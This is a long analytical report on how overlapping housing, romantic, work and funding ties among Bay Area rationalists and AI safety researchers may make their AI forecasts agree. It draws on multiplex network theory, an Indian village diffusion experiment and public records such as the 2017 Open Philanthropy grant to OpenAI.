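# Overlapping personal and professional ties among Bay Area rationalists and AI safety researchers, and the correlation of their beliefs

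## The community and the beliefs in question

Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers are overlapping groups, and they overlap most in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many people who work there on the risks of advanced AI also live with, befriend, date, employ or fund one another. Members and outside critics have both wondered whether these people influence each other's views on AI, so that forecasts that seem to have been reached independently were not.

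Rationalists, in the sense used here, are the readers and writers who gathered, from 2006 on, around a few blogs about how to reason better. The blogs discussed how to notice common biases in human judgment and how to treat beliefs as probabilities that change with evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote for the first of these blogs and in 2009 launched LessWrong, a forum that is still the movement's main meeting place online. He was already writing about the dangers of AI by then, so the topic was part of the movement from the start.

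Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and act on the answer. The movement took its name in 2011, and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape it. It focused on global poverty at first, but a large part of the movement has since turned to threats to humanity's survival, with AI a major concern.

AI safety research is more an occupation than a movement. People in the field study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, through theory, policy or experiments on existing models. Many of them, especially in universities and government institutes, have no connection with the other two groups.

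People disagree about how far these circles form a single community. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments*, a post by the organiser of LessWrong's community survey, lists AI alignment and effective altruism among the forum's branches and descendants. Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years and has friends among them, groups the whole landscape together as the "EA formation" in *EA Safety* (2026). Some insiders would object, since some rationalists reject the effective altruist label and some effective altruists find the rationalists odd. Still, the circles overlap enough in the Bay Area to need a shared name, so this report refers to the local circles together as "the community".

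### A community without a list

None of the three groups keeps a membership list, and the nearest substitute is a voluntary survey. The call for the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* describes the demographic answers as "our best view" of who is in the community, and it invites responses from readers who consider themselves only adjacent to it. Without a list, researchers who want to measure beliefs can't draw a random sample or tell who is missing. People who drifted away because they disagreed are probably among the most likely to be missing.

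The online readership is much bigger than the local scene. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses to the survey run by Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the Bay Area psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), mingyuan wrote that Berkeley had "multiple hundreds of rationalists" who were too settled in their jobs to move elsewhere together. The term "Bay Area" is also slightly too broad, since maia reported in *PSA* (2023) that San Francisco loses its rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland, across the bay, as other cities do.

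Effective altruists are more scattered. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 5.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area and 6.7% in London, while most lived outside the major hubs. Unusually few Bay Area respondents belonged to a local effective altruism group. Elsey and Moss suggest that people in older communities often stay involved without joining one, which fits the Bay Area, where community members see each other at work and at home.

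*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Its figures for twelve technical groups headquartered in the Bay Area, including the AI company Anthropic, the testing organisation METR and the start-up Goodfire, add up to roughly 200, or a third of the technical total. All these numbers are probably low, since they cover only organisations that the author found. A researcher at one Berkeley centre also replied that it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 listed.

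The community as a whole probably has between several hundred and a couple of thousand members, depending on how loosely it is defined. Either way, it is small for a group with so much influence on how the world thinks about AI risk.

### How the Bay Area became the centre

The first institution to arrive was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 and which moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* quotes the institute's explanation that the move would keep it "in better contact with donors" and help it find staff and collaborators. The institute later settled in Berkeley and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI safe, but it now mainly campaigns and works on policy.

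The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, began in 2012 as a MIRI spin-off. According to LessWrong's summary of CFAR's 2017 impact report, having "moved to the Bay Area due to CFAR" was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. CFAR was rating its own graduates, so the impact finding deserves some suspicion. The report still shows that some people came to live in the community because one of its institutions drew them there.

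GiveWell, which researches where a donated dollar does the most good, decided in 2012 to move from New York to San Francisco and had completed the move by February 2013. By then it was working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became a major funder of AI safety work. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

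80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, moved its team from Britain to the Bay Area over 2016 and 2017 but went back in 2019.

Meanwhile, AI organisations were opening nearby. OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how AI systems can learn and serve human preferences. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. Someone starting an AI safety organisation today would have a good reason to put it in the area even if no donors or rationalists had lived there. This complicates any explanation based on social ties, because people who live near the AI companies can hear the same news early whether or not they are friends.

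Smaller organisations grew up around these, along with a few allied ones elsewhere. The founding years below come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, except those for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone. Lightcone's year is 2021, when the LessWrong team took that name, according to the EA Forum.

| Organisation | Founded | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2012 | Supports effective altruist groups and conferences; began in Oxford |
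| AI Impacts | 2014 | Studies when and how AI might transform the world, partly by surveying AI researchers |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Does theoretical research on alignment |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Works on "AI control": getting safe use out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
| Constellation | 2021 | Runs a shared Berkeley office and fellowships for people in AI safety |
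| MATS | 2021 | Pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2021 | Runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, an event campus in Berkeley |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Does safety research and runs FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley |
| METR | 2023 | Measures what AI systems can do on their own, and whether that is dangerous |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI |
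| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development |

LessWrong users have long argued about whether any of this has been good for the people involved. In 2017 a user called bendini complained that enthusiastic people would move to Berkeley, fall silent online, and after six months not "seem like the person you once knew". A few months later mingyuan called the move one of the best things a person could do about threats to humanity's survival, because it put them among hundreds of like-minded people and potential collaborators. Neither offered data, but both assumed that living there changes what people do, and bendini suspected that it also changes who they are.

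### Timelines, alignment difficulty and strategy

Three beliefs divide people who worry about AI, and the rest of the argument turns on them.

A person's *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. Short timelines put this a few years off. In a statement reproduced by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warn that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research". Some critics regard the whole idea as a distraction. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people in AI safety and governance for MIT Technology Review, contrasts them with AI ethics researchers, who tend to think that others have overstated the speed of progress and have often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction. Views within the community vary less,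 and people there are more likely to argue over whether the date is 2029 or 2045.

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over years. "My timeline is 2032" usually means that the speaker thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by 2032. Two people can share that median and still disagree sharply about earlier dates, if one gives a 30% chance by 2028 and the other gives 5%. They may also have different milestones in mind. AI that can automate AI research might come years before AI that can do most people's jobs, so some disagreements over dates come from different definitions.

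*Alignment difficulty* is how hard a person thinks it is to make very capable AI do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, are near the pessimistic extreme, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Optimists think developers can find and fix failures as they appear, much as engineers do with other technologies, and that improved versions of today's training methods will probably be enough. Beliefs about alignment difficulty concern what happens once very capable AI exists, not when it will exist.

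*Strategy* is a person's view of what to do. Kaste's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, includes Soares among those who want to slow or stop AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where video makers got advice on how to warn their audiences that AI could wipe out humankind. Some of the movement's campaigners want work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to stop at once. Other people with the same fears take jobs at AI companies, reasoning that someone will build these systems anyway and that it is better if careful people are involved. The statement that Clark reproduces takes an intermediate position, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools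 to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

### How the three beliefs come apart

People in the community often summarize how alarmed they are with a single number, "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two people can give the same number and still disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Suppose one researcher gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives by 2035, and a 5% chance that its arrival then leads to a catastrophic failure of alignment by that date. A second researcher gives 20% to each. Both put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2035 at 4% (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

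Beliefs about AI timelines are connected to beliefs about alignment. Short timelines leave fewer years for research, which is a reason to expect alignment to go worse. But someone may hold short timelines because they think present methods are enough to build advanced AI. If so, safety work on present models is more likely to carry over to later ones, which is a reason to expect alignment to go better. A person with long timelines can also be pessimistic about alignment if they think the problem is so hard that even thirty years will not be enough.

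People's choice of strategy is even less closely tied to their other beliefs. Of two people who both expect very capable AI within five years and think alignment is very hard, one may work at an AI company while the other protests outside it. They may disagree about whether governments could enforce a halt, or whether an insider can slow anything down. MIRI's staff, for example, thought alignment was hard both when they were researching it and when they largely gave up that research for campaigning.

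If everyone in one house or office held the same three views, the logic of the subject alone would not explain their agreement. Nor would the agreement prove that they had persuaded each other. They might have chosen to live or work together because they already agreed, or they might have read the same papers.

When people who share houses and employers also share forecasts, it is hard to tell why they agree and how much weight others should give their agreement. One example is The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders and others. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) found the October 2026 gathering warm and chatty on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath. Attendees could have caught that mood from one another, but they had also all lived through the same year of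 AI news.

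## What a multiplex tie is and how it spreads ideas

Network researchers call a relationship *multiplex* when it connects two people in more than one way. Two people who talk at a conference like The Curve have a multiplex tie if, for example, they also share an office and a house. Both theory and a field experiment in Indian villages suggest that plain news travels more slowly in a community full of multiplex ties. These ties are more likely to help with ideas that people adopt only after several nudges, but it is unclear whether a forecast about AI is one of them.

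### One set of people, several networks

Researchers studied multiplex ties before the term existed. In the 1930s, they diagrammed six kinds of interaction among 14 people in a single workroom. Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues (2013), in *Multilayer Networks*, cite two sources for the term "multiplex": the anthropologist Max Gluckman's 1955 book on the judicial process among the Barotse of Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) and Lois Verbrugge's 1979 article on adult friendships. They warn that reducing a social system to a single kind of tie is "often an extremely crude approximation of reality".

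Formally, a multiplex network consists of one set of people, V, and a separate graph for each *layer*, or kind of relationship. The graphs are (V, E₁), (V, E₂) and so on, where each E is the list of pairs who have that relationship. For this community, the natural layers are housing, friendship, romance, employment and funding. A pair on at least two of the lists has a multiplex tie. Kivelä and colleagues also allow people to be missing from some layers, which suits this community, where some people live alone or have no employer.

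*Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) also describes links between layers, but these only connect each person to themselves in another layer. Someone who hears an argument from a housemate over breakfast can repeat it at the office to colleagues who have never met the housemate. A view can therefore spread across the whole community even if no single layer connects everyone.

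### Measuring overlap

If exactly the same pairs turned up in every layer, researchers could merge the layers and lose nothing. The less the layers resemble each other, the more a merged network hides. A simple way to measure the overlap for one person is to count all their links in all layers, then divide by the number of links they would have if every contact were a contact in every layer:

overlap score = total links ÷ (number of contacts × number of layers)

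*Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion* (Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses this score for households in Indian villages. The score ranges from 1/L, for someone who has a different contact for every purpose, to 1, for someone who has the same contacts for every purpose.

Suppose a researcher in Berkeley has four contacts. One is a housemate, friend and colleague (three links), one is a partner and friend (two links), one is only a colleague and one is only a funder. That makes seven links out of a possible 20 (four contacts × five layers), so the score is 0.35. The lowest possible score is 0.2, when each contact has only one link.

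The score depends heavily on which layers the interviewer asks about. If the interviewer leaves out romance and funding, the funder drops out of the network, the partner counts only as a friend, and the score rises to 5 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.56. Scores from two surveys are comparable only if the surveys asked about the same relationships. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe their measure as one of many potential ones.

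The score also doesn't measure whether a person is well connected. For that, Aleta and colleagues describe a "participation coefficient", which measures how evenly a person's links are spread across the layers. A manager with fifty colleagues but no social life in the community would have low participation. Someone with ten housemates, ten friends and ten colleagues in the community would have fewer links but high participation, and would probably have more chances to bring an opinion from the office into people's homes.

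### What a multiplex tie is not

Multiplex ties are easy to confuse with strong ties, dense networks and conflicts of interest. Suppose two programmers work for the same large AI company and rent rooms in the same twelve-person house, but are on different teams, keep different hours and rarely say more than hello. Their tie is multiplex because it covers both housing and employment. It isn't strong, because they aren't close and spend little time together. If most of their other acquaintances don't know one another, the network around them isn't dense. Neither has a conflict of interest, because neither manages, funds or assesses the other.

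Strong ties, dense networks and conflicts of interest can also exist without multiplex ties. Old school friends who ring each other every Sunday can have a strong tie through friendship alone. Twenty office staff who all know each other, but only from work, form a network that is as dense as possible. A researcher who owns shares in the company whose models she is testing has a conflict of interest even if she knows nobody there.

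The distinctions affect what a disclosure rule for conflicts of interest would cover. Such a rule would not apply to the two programmers, even if they talked one evening and changed each other's minds about AI.

### The village experiment

Chandrasekhar and colleagues studied nearly 30,000 households in 143 villages in the south Indian state of Karnataka. In 75 villages, interviewers had asked about seven kinds of tie, such as whom people visited, whom they would borrow 50 rupees from, and whom they would ask for help getting to a hospital. In the other 68, they had asked about four: socialising, borrowing kerosene or rice, giving advice, and helping with decisions.

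The correlation between most pairs of layers was above 0.5, so knowing who gave advice to whom was a good but imperfect guide to who borrowed rice from whom. Neither belonging to the same subcaste nor living close together was much use as a guide to real relationships. In the 68 villages, a household shared its subcaste with about 53 others on average, but had only four to six links in each layer the interviewers asked about.

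This suggests that easily available data could mislead anyone studying the Bay Area. Living in Berkeley or posting on LessWrong, like belonging to a subcaste, puts a person in a category with hundreds of others, most of whom they may never talk to. A researcher would need to ask people whom they live with, work with and turn to for advice.

The 68 villages had also taken part in an experiment. In each one, researchers chose three or five people at random and told them about a promotion. Anyone who made a free call to a certain number could later roll a pair of dice for a cash prize, or for a mobile phone if they rolled a twelve. The average prize was worth more than half a day's wage, and telling a neighbour about the promotion didn't reduce anyone's winnings. The researchers then counted the calls from each village.

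The news spread further when the people who heard it first were central in the village network, meaning roughly that they could reach many others through short chains of contacts. Centrality in the advice layer was the best predictor. Villages where the first hearers' centrality in that layer was one standard deviation higher made about 5.6 more calls, compared with an average of 8.7 calls per village. Adding other layers improved the prediction.

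To test the effect of overlap, Chandrasekhar and colleagues split the villages at the median overlap score. In low-overlap villages, an increase of one standard deviation in the first hearers' centrality brought 0.052 more calls per household, or about ten more calls in a village of average size. In high-overlap villages, the same increase brought only 0.013 more calls per household, or between two and three more in a village of average size. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022).

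The abstract gives a simpler version of the finding, that villages with more overlap had less diffusion. The evidence for that version is weaker, since the direct difference between high- and low-overlap villages is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The researchers also didn't assign overlap at random, so high-overlap villages may differ from the others in ways that also slow the spread of news. Still, their theory predicts this result.

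### When one contact is enough

The theory depends on the distinction between simple and complex contagion, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues take from the sociologists Mark Granovetter and Damon Centola. In a *simple contagion*, one contact with someone who has the disease or the news is enough to pass it on. In a *complex contagion*, a person needs several contacts before adopting a belief or practice, perhaps because it takes more thought or reinforcement to seem attractive.

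A person's two links can lead to two different friends or to the same friend in two layers. Suppose each friend has heard some news with probability ρ and, if so, passes it on along each link with probability q. With two different friends, the person's chance of hearing the news is 2ρq − ρ²q². With one friend it is 2ρq − ρq², which is lower whenever ρ is less than 1. If ρ and q are both 0.5, the chances are about 44% with two friends and 38% with one. The second link to the same friend adds nothing if that friend hasn't heard the news, and often adds nothing if they have, because they may already have passed it on through the first link.

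This calculation treats conversations at home and at work as independent. They probably aren't, since a housemate who is excited about a story is likely to tell it in both places. That makes stacked links even worse for spreading news. The result reverses only if a friend who tells someone in one layer becomes much less likely to tell them in the other, as when people avoid repeating themselves. Two friends are at least as good as one exactly when the chance that an informed friend passes the news on in both layers is at least ρq².

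Chandrasekhar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a whole population, in which people can forget the news and hear it again. Under the same kind of condition, the share of people who have the news ends up higher when ties overlap less.

### When it takes more than one

The result changes if people need to hear an idea twice before they take it up. Suppose one informed person has six links, and the idea passes along each with probability 0.1. The person might have one link to each of six people, or three links to each of two people. The table gives the average number of people who take up the idea in each case.

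| How the six links are arranged | One transmission is enough | Two transmissions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One link to each of six people | 0.60 | 0 |
| Three links to each of two people, independent of each other | 0.54 | 0.056 |
| Three links to each of two people, all used or none used | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the second row, the chance that all three links fail is 0.9³ = 0.729, so each of the two people hears the idea with probability 0.271. The chance that at least two of the three work is 0.028, and doubling that gives 0.056. With six separate people, nobody can hear the idea twice from the same informed person, so nobody adopts it.

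The third row covers a person who either brings the subject up at home, at work and among friends or never mentions it. In this case, overlap most hinders the spread of news and most helps the spread of ideas that need repetition.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that stacked links help a complex contagion when few people have the idea and each link seldom passes it on, but hinder it when many people have the idea and links often pass it on. Suppose someone has six links and needs two transmissions to adopt an idea. If 10% of their contacts hold the idea and each link works 10% of the time, the chance of adoption is about 0.15% when the links go to six people and 0.62% when they go to two, three to each. With so few contacts holding the idea, the person is most likely to adopt it by hearing it repeatedly from one of them. If 80% of contacts hold the idea and each link works half the time,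 the chances are 77% with six people and 73% with two. By then most people will have already heard the idea once and need only one more source who has it, as in a simple contagion.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on the real village networks. When one transmission was enough, more overlap consistently went with less spread. When two were needed, more overlap went with more spread if the idea was rare and less if it was common.

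If these models apply to the community at all, overlapping ties should matter most for ideas that are new and unpopular. The view that advanced AI could be very dangerous is no longer rare among people in Bay Area AI safety, so adding more ties among the same few friends would do little to spread it further. But a new and unusual proposal about strategy might catch on in a house where the same people hear about it every day, and not among people who see each other once a month.

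### Does a second role replace a friend or add to one?

All of these comparisons hold the number of links fixed, so a person who works with their housemate has one fewer colleague elsewhere. That is sometimes realistic, because people have limited time, but two housemates who start working together may gain a link without losing another. In the example above, an informed person with one link to each of two people would inform 0.2 people on average. Adding two more links to each raises that to 0.54. Overlap reduces the number informed only in comparison with spreading the same six links across six people, which would inform 0.6 on average.

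This explains a result that seems to contradict the village study. *Diffusion dynamics on multiplex networks* (Gómez, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, 2012) models something that flows between neighbours like heat, until everyone has the same amount. Each person has a separate level in each of two layers, with some flow between them. When that flow is fast, the joined layers even out faster than the slower layer would alone, and for some pairs of networks faster than either would alone. When it is slow, it becomes the bottleneck, as it might in a house where nobody discusses work. The two results can both be true because Gómez and colleagues compare joined layers with separate ones, while Chandrasekhar and colleagues move a fixed number of links around.

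Which comparison suits the Bay Area depends on how people would spend their time if they didn't live and work with the same people. In the villages, households with more links tended to have lower overlap scores, which hints that overlapping ties often replace ties to other people. Women's networks also overlapped more than men's. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that this is because many women move to their husband's village when they marry, and have to build a new network while taking on a lot of work. Someone who moves to Berkeley for a job and finds a room through a colleague may likewise rely on a few people for everything at first. If so, newcomers would hear news from fewer people than long-time residents do, but would hear their housemates' theories more often.

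### Two exposures, one source

The models of complex contagion count each transmission separately, even when several come from the same person. If a housemate says over breakfast that AI will automate AI research by 2028, and says it again at the office that afternoon, the listener has received two transmissions but heard only one person's opinion. A listener who wants confirmation from a second person should give the repeat no weight. Stacked links then lose their advantage, and every figure in the right-hand column of the table becomes zero, because there is only one informed person to hear from.

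People may not actually discount repeats, and researchers who model how people average their friends' opinions have studied the danger of double counting. But a second conversation with the same person can also give a careful listener new evidence. The housemate might give only a conclusion at breakfast and show the data behind it at work, or the listener might think of an objection on the way in and want to hear the reply. People who live and work together have more chances for these follow-up conversations.

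What people say in each layer therefore matters, as well as how many layers there are. Chandrasekhar and colleagues partly account for this by letting the chance of transmission differ between layers. In their example, a neighbour is more likely to mention a new loan programme to someone who comes for advice than to someone who comes to borrow rice. Similarly, colleagues in AI safety probably discuss forecasts more often than people who only share a house, so a link between two colleagues may spread ideas more than its one-fifth share of the overlap score implies.

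### Is a forecast more like news or like a costly practice?

The village experiment measured whether people called a phone number, which didn't require them to change their minds about anything difficult. The call was free and the prize was worth having, so most people probably needed to hear about it only once. However, Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that their results would also fit a complex contagion with a low threshold, since they couldn't observe each conversation.

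Some information in the community is just as easy to take in. One conversation is enough to learn that a company has released a new model, or that a respected colleague now expects AI to match people at most work by 2030. The village evidence suggests that both kinds of news would reach more people through many separate ties than through a few multiplex ones.

Neither kind of contagion describes well how someone comes to adopt the colleague's forecast, rather than just know about it. In the models, a person either has the idea or doesn't, but a forecast can change gradually, with no threshold. Someone whose median timeline is 2040 can move it to 2038 after one conversation and to 2037 after another. People with long timelines can also persuade them to move it later, whereas someone who hasn't heard about a prize draw can't make a neighbour forget it.

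Beliefs about alignment difficulty may come closer to a complex contagion, because they rest on long arguments that few people accept at first hearing. Strategy comes closest, because quitting a job at an AI company or joining a campaign for a pause can mean losing money and friends, and many people do it only after several others have encouraged them. Even a belief that shifts gradually can lead to a sudden decision like this. A student whose timeline shortens by a few months with each conversation may conclude after the fifth that there is no time left to finish a doctorate. An observer who saw only the decision might mistakenly think that the first four conversations had no effect.

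Researchers could tell some of these possibilities apart if they had good records of whom each person talks to, in which layers, and when each person's forecast or plans changed. If a view spreads like news, people with many different contacts should tend to pick it up first. If it needs repetition, the early adopters should include more people who live and work with one of its first supporters. If listeners want independent confirmation, adoption should depend on how many different supporters they know, not on how many roles each one plays in their lives. Any such test would also have to allow for selection, since people may have moved in with that early supporter because they already partly agreed with the view.

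## Where housing, friendship, romance, work and funding overlap

Nobody seems to have mapped the community's social network the way researchers mapped those of villages in Karnataka. The public evidence is scattered across adverts for rooms, newcomers' guides, grant pages, company filings and journalism. It is enough to establish that some people share a home, work and funding with the same few others, but not to establish how many do or to calculate an overlap score for the whole community.

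### Housing

The best-documented cluster of houses is on Ward Street in Berkeley. By the summer of 2017, four rationalist group houses were close together there, and residents were advertising for people to rent four more nearby, which had about 20 bedrooms in total. They hoped to make the street a centre of the community. The founder of one of the original houses had started it by inviting a list of people who seemed especially good to live with. The adverts don't show how many people took the rooms or whether the cluster lasted.

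Members disagree on how typical such houses are. One Bay Area rationalist said a large part of their social circle lived in group houses, usually of three to five people in their twenties or early thirties. Another, who also knew many local rationalists, could name only two in shared housing, and neither had chosen housemates because they were rationalists. Both could be right about their own friends, since people in group houses tend to know others who live in them. Anyone who estimates the number from their own acquaintances will therefore probably get it wrong.

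By 2022, members were telling newcomers to expect to live in a house or flat shared by three to nine people. A private room within a 15-minute walk of downtown Berkeley, where the main shared offices were, cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and a place in a shared room cost $900 to $1,200. Two of the group houses held monthly dinners for local effective altruists, so people who lived elsewhere could hear what the residents were discussing.

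Group living is common in the Bay Area, including among people who aren't rationalists. In *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, a 2024 magazine article, Ruiz and You describe 20-person co-ops with chore schedules, houses for start-up founders, and a home where six adults were raising three children. A spreadsheet that circulates among organisers tracked 50 houses. Ruiz and You attribute the practice to very high rents and a stock of old Victorian mansions with many bedrooms. In some houses, a prospective member sublets for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether they can stay. Residents chosen this way may already have agreed with each other before they moved in.

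### Friendship and romance

Friendships and romances leave fewer public records than leases do. The best general evidence about them is the advice that members give to newcomers. In 2022 members recommended house parties, picnics, climbing trips and meals at the shared offices, though visitors to the offices needed an invitation from a member. They also mentioned that many people in the local community were polyamorous, and that many used a website called Reciprocity. Its users mark which of their Facebook friends they would like to befriend or date, and learn of a match only if the interest is mutual. Members also warned that having so many funders and organisations in one place created complicated social dynamics that newcomers might miss.

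Polyamory matters here only because it can connect more people through romantic ties. Monogamous couples form separate pairs at any one time, so an idea that spread only between partners would reach just one other person. If some people have several partners, the pairs can link into chains, and the idea could spread further. In practice, ideas also spread through friends and colleagues, so the difference may be small.

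The strongest published claim comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the organisations the article discusses. According to the article, it would be hard to find a Bay Area AI safety researcher without "a handful of close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in their own office or at a leading AI company. It adds that researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles sometimes live with, date and socialise online with only each other.

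These are a reporter's generalisations, not survey results, and "sometimes" could mean a handful of people or hundreds. But the article is consistent with what members tell newcomers. Transformer also has little financial reason to exaggerate, since the article criticises a field that Transformer's own funder helped to build.

### Work

Shared offices bring together people whose employers are formally separate. In mid-2022, Redwood Research's team of about 30 ran the Constellation office in Berkeley. Staff from Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), MIRI, AI Impacts, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the FTX Future Fund also worked there. The Future Fund was a grantmaker that closed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November. Grantmakers could therefore eat lunch beside people who lived on their grants or might apply for one. A second office, run by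 Lightcone, had about 40 users in a typical week and had given access to about 140 people. Both offices were selective, and applicants who didn't get in might never learn why.

People also keep their ties when they change jobs. The small testing organisation METR, for example, began as a project of ARC, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that it has hired people who used to work for Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR therefore has personal links to the companies it tests, the people who fund the field and the government.

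A similar overlap affects who reads whose research. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities had given for not publishing in mainstream venues. One, as quoted in Transformer, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers and that they were too busy.

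The AI companies are now much bigger than the community, though. Anthropic has about 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart that The Information last updated in May 2026. The chart also shows OpenAI alumni in various departments. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that February. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, but only about 1% of Anthropic's staff. Many employees probably have no more to do with the community than other technology workers in the city do, and the well-documented ties mostly involve founders and people in safety roles.

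### Funding

Coefficient Giving is the donor that AI safety groups most depend on. Transformer puts its grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. Across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare, Coefficient has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In November 2025, it granted $36 million to Redwood Research. When Smith asked whether AI safety organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that Redwood's kind of infrastructure "clearly would not".

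This money's share of the field's total funding is less clear. According to Transformer, the funder acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. The percentage would depend on whether to count government institutes and the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves, both of which have grown.

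A dominant funder can make a field's beliefs look alike without changing anyone's mind. If grantmakers prefer people who share their view of AI risk, those people can afford to stay in the field and others gradually leave. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Many supporters of this research took it up for scientific reasons, so Hendrycks's explanation is at most partial.

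The sources of money are about to change. Anthropic's share sale closed in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares before the sale, calculated from figures in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $58.90 a share, the price in the company's last private funding round, 80% of that holding would be worth about $80 billion, more than eleven times what Coefficient Giving has ever given to all causes. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or politics.

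This could give the field more donors, as Coefficient Giving asked, but also tie those donors more closely to one company. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, though Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." TNW, a technology news site, argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny.

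Organisations that review AI companies have taken different approaches to such money. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked in March 2026, MIRI, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

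### Several ties between the same people

The clearest public record of overlapping ties is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), a March 2017 page explaining a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. A short section near the end discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, add that the engaged couple lived with Dario Amodei. The table lists these ties pair by pair.

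| Pair in March 2017 | Home | Couple or family | Work | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | Same house | Future brothers-in-law | Amodei advised Open Philanthropy | Head of the funder, researcher at the grantee |
| Karnofsky and Christiano | Same house | None disclosed | Christiano advised Open Philanthropy | Head of the funder, researcher at the grantee |
| Dario Amodei and Christiano | Same house | None disclosed | Colleagues at OpenAI, both advisers to Open Philanthropy | None disclosed |
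| Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | Same house | Engaged | None disclosed | None disclosed |

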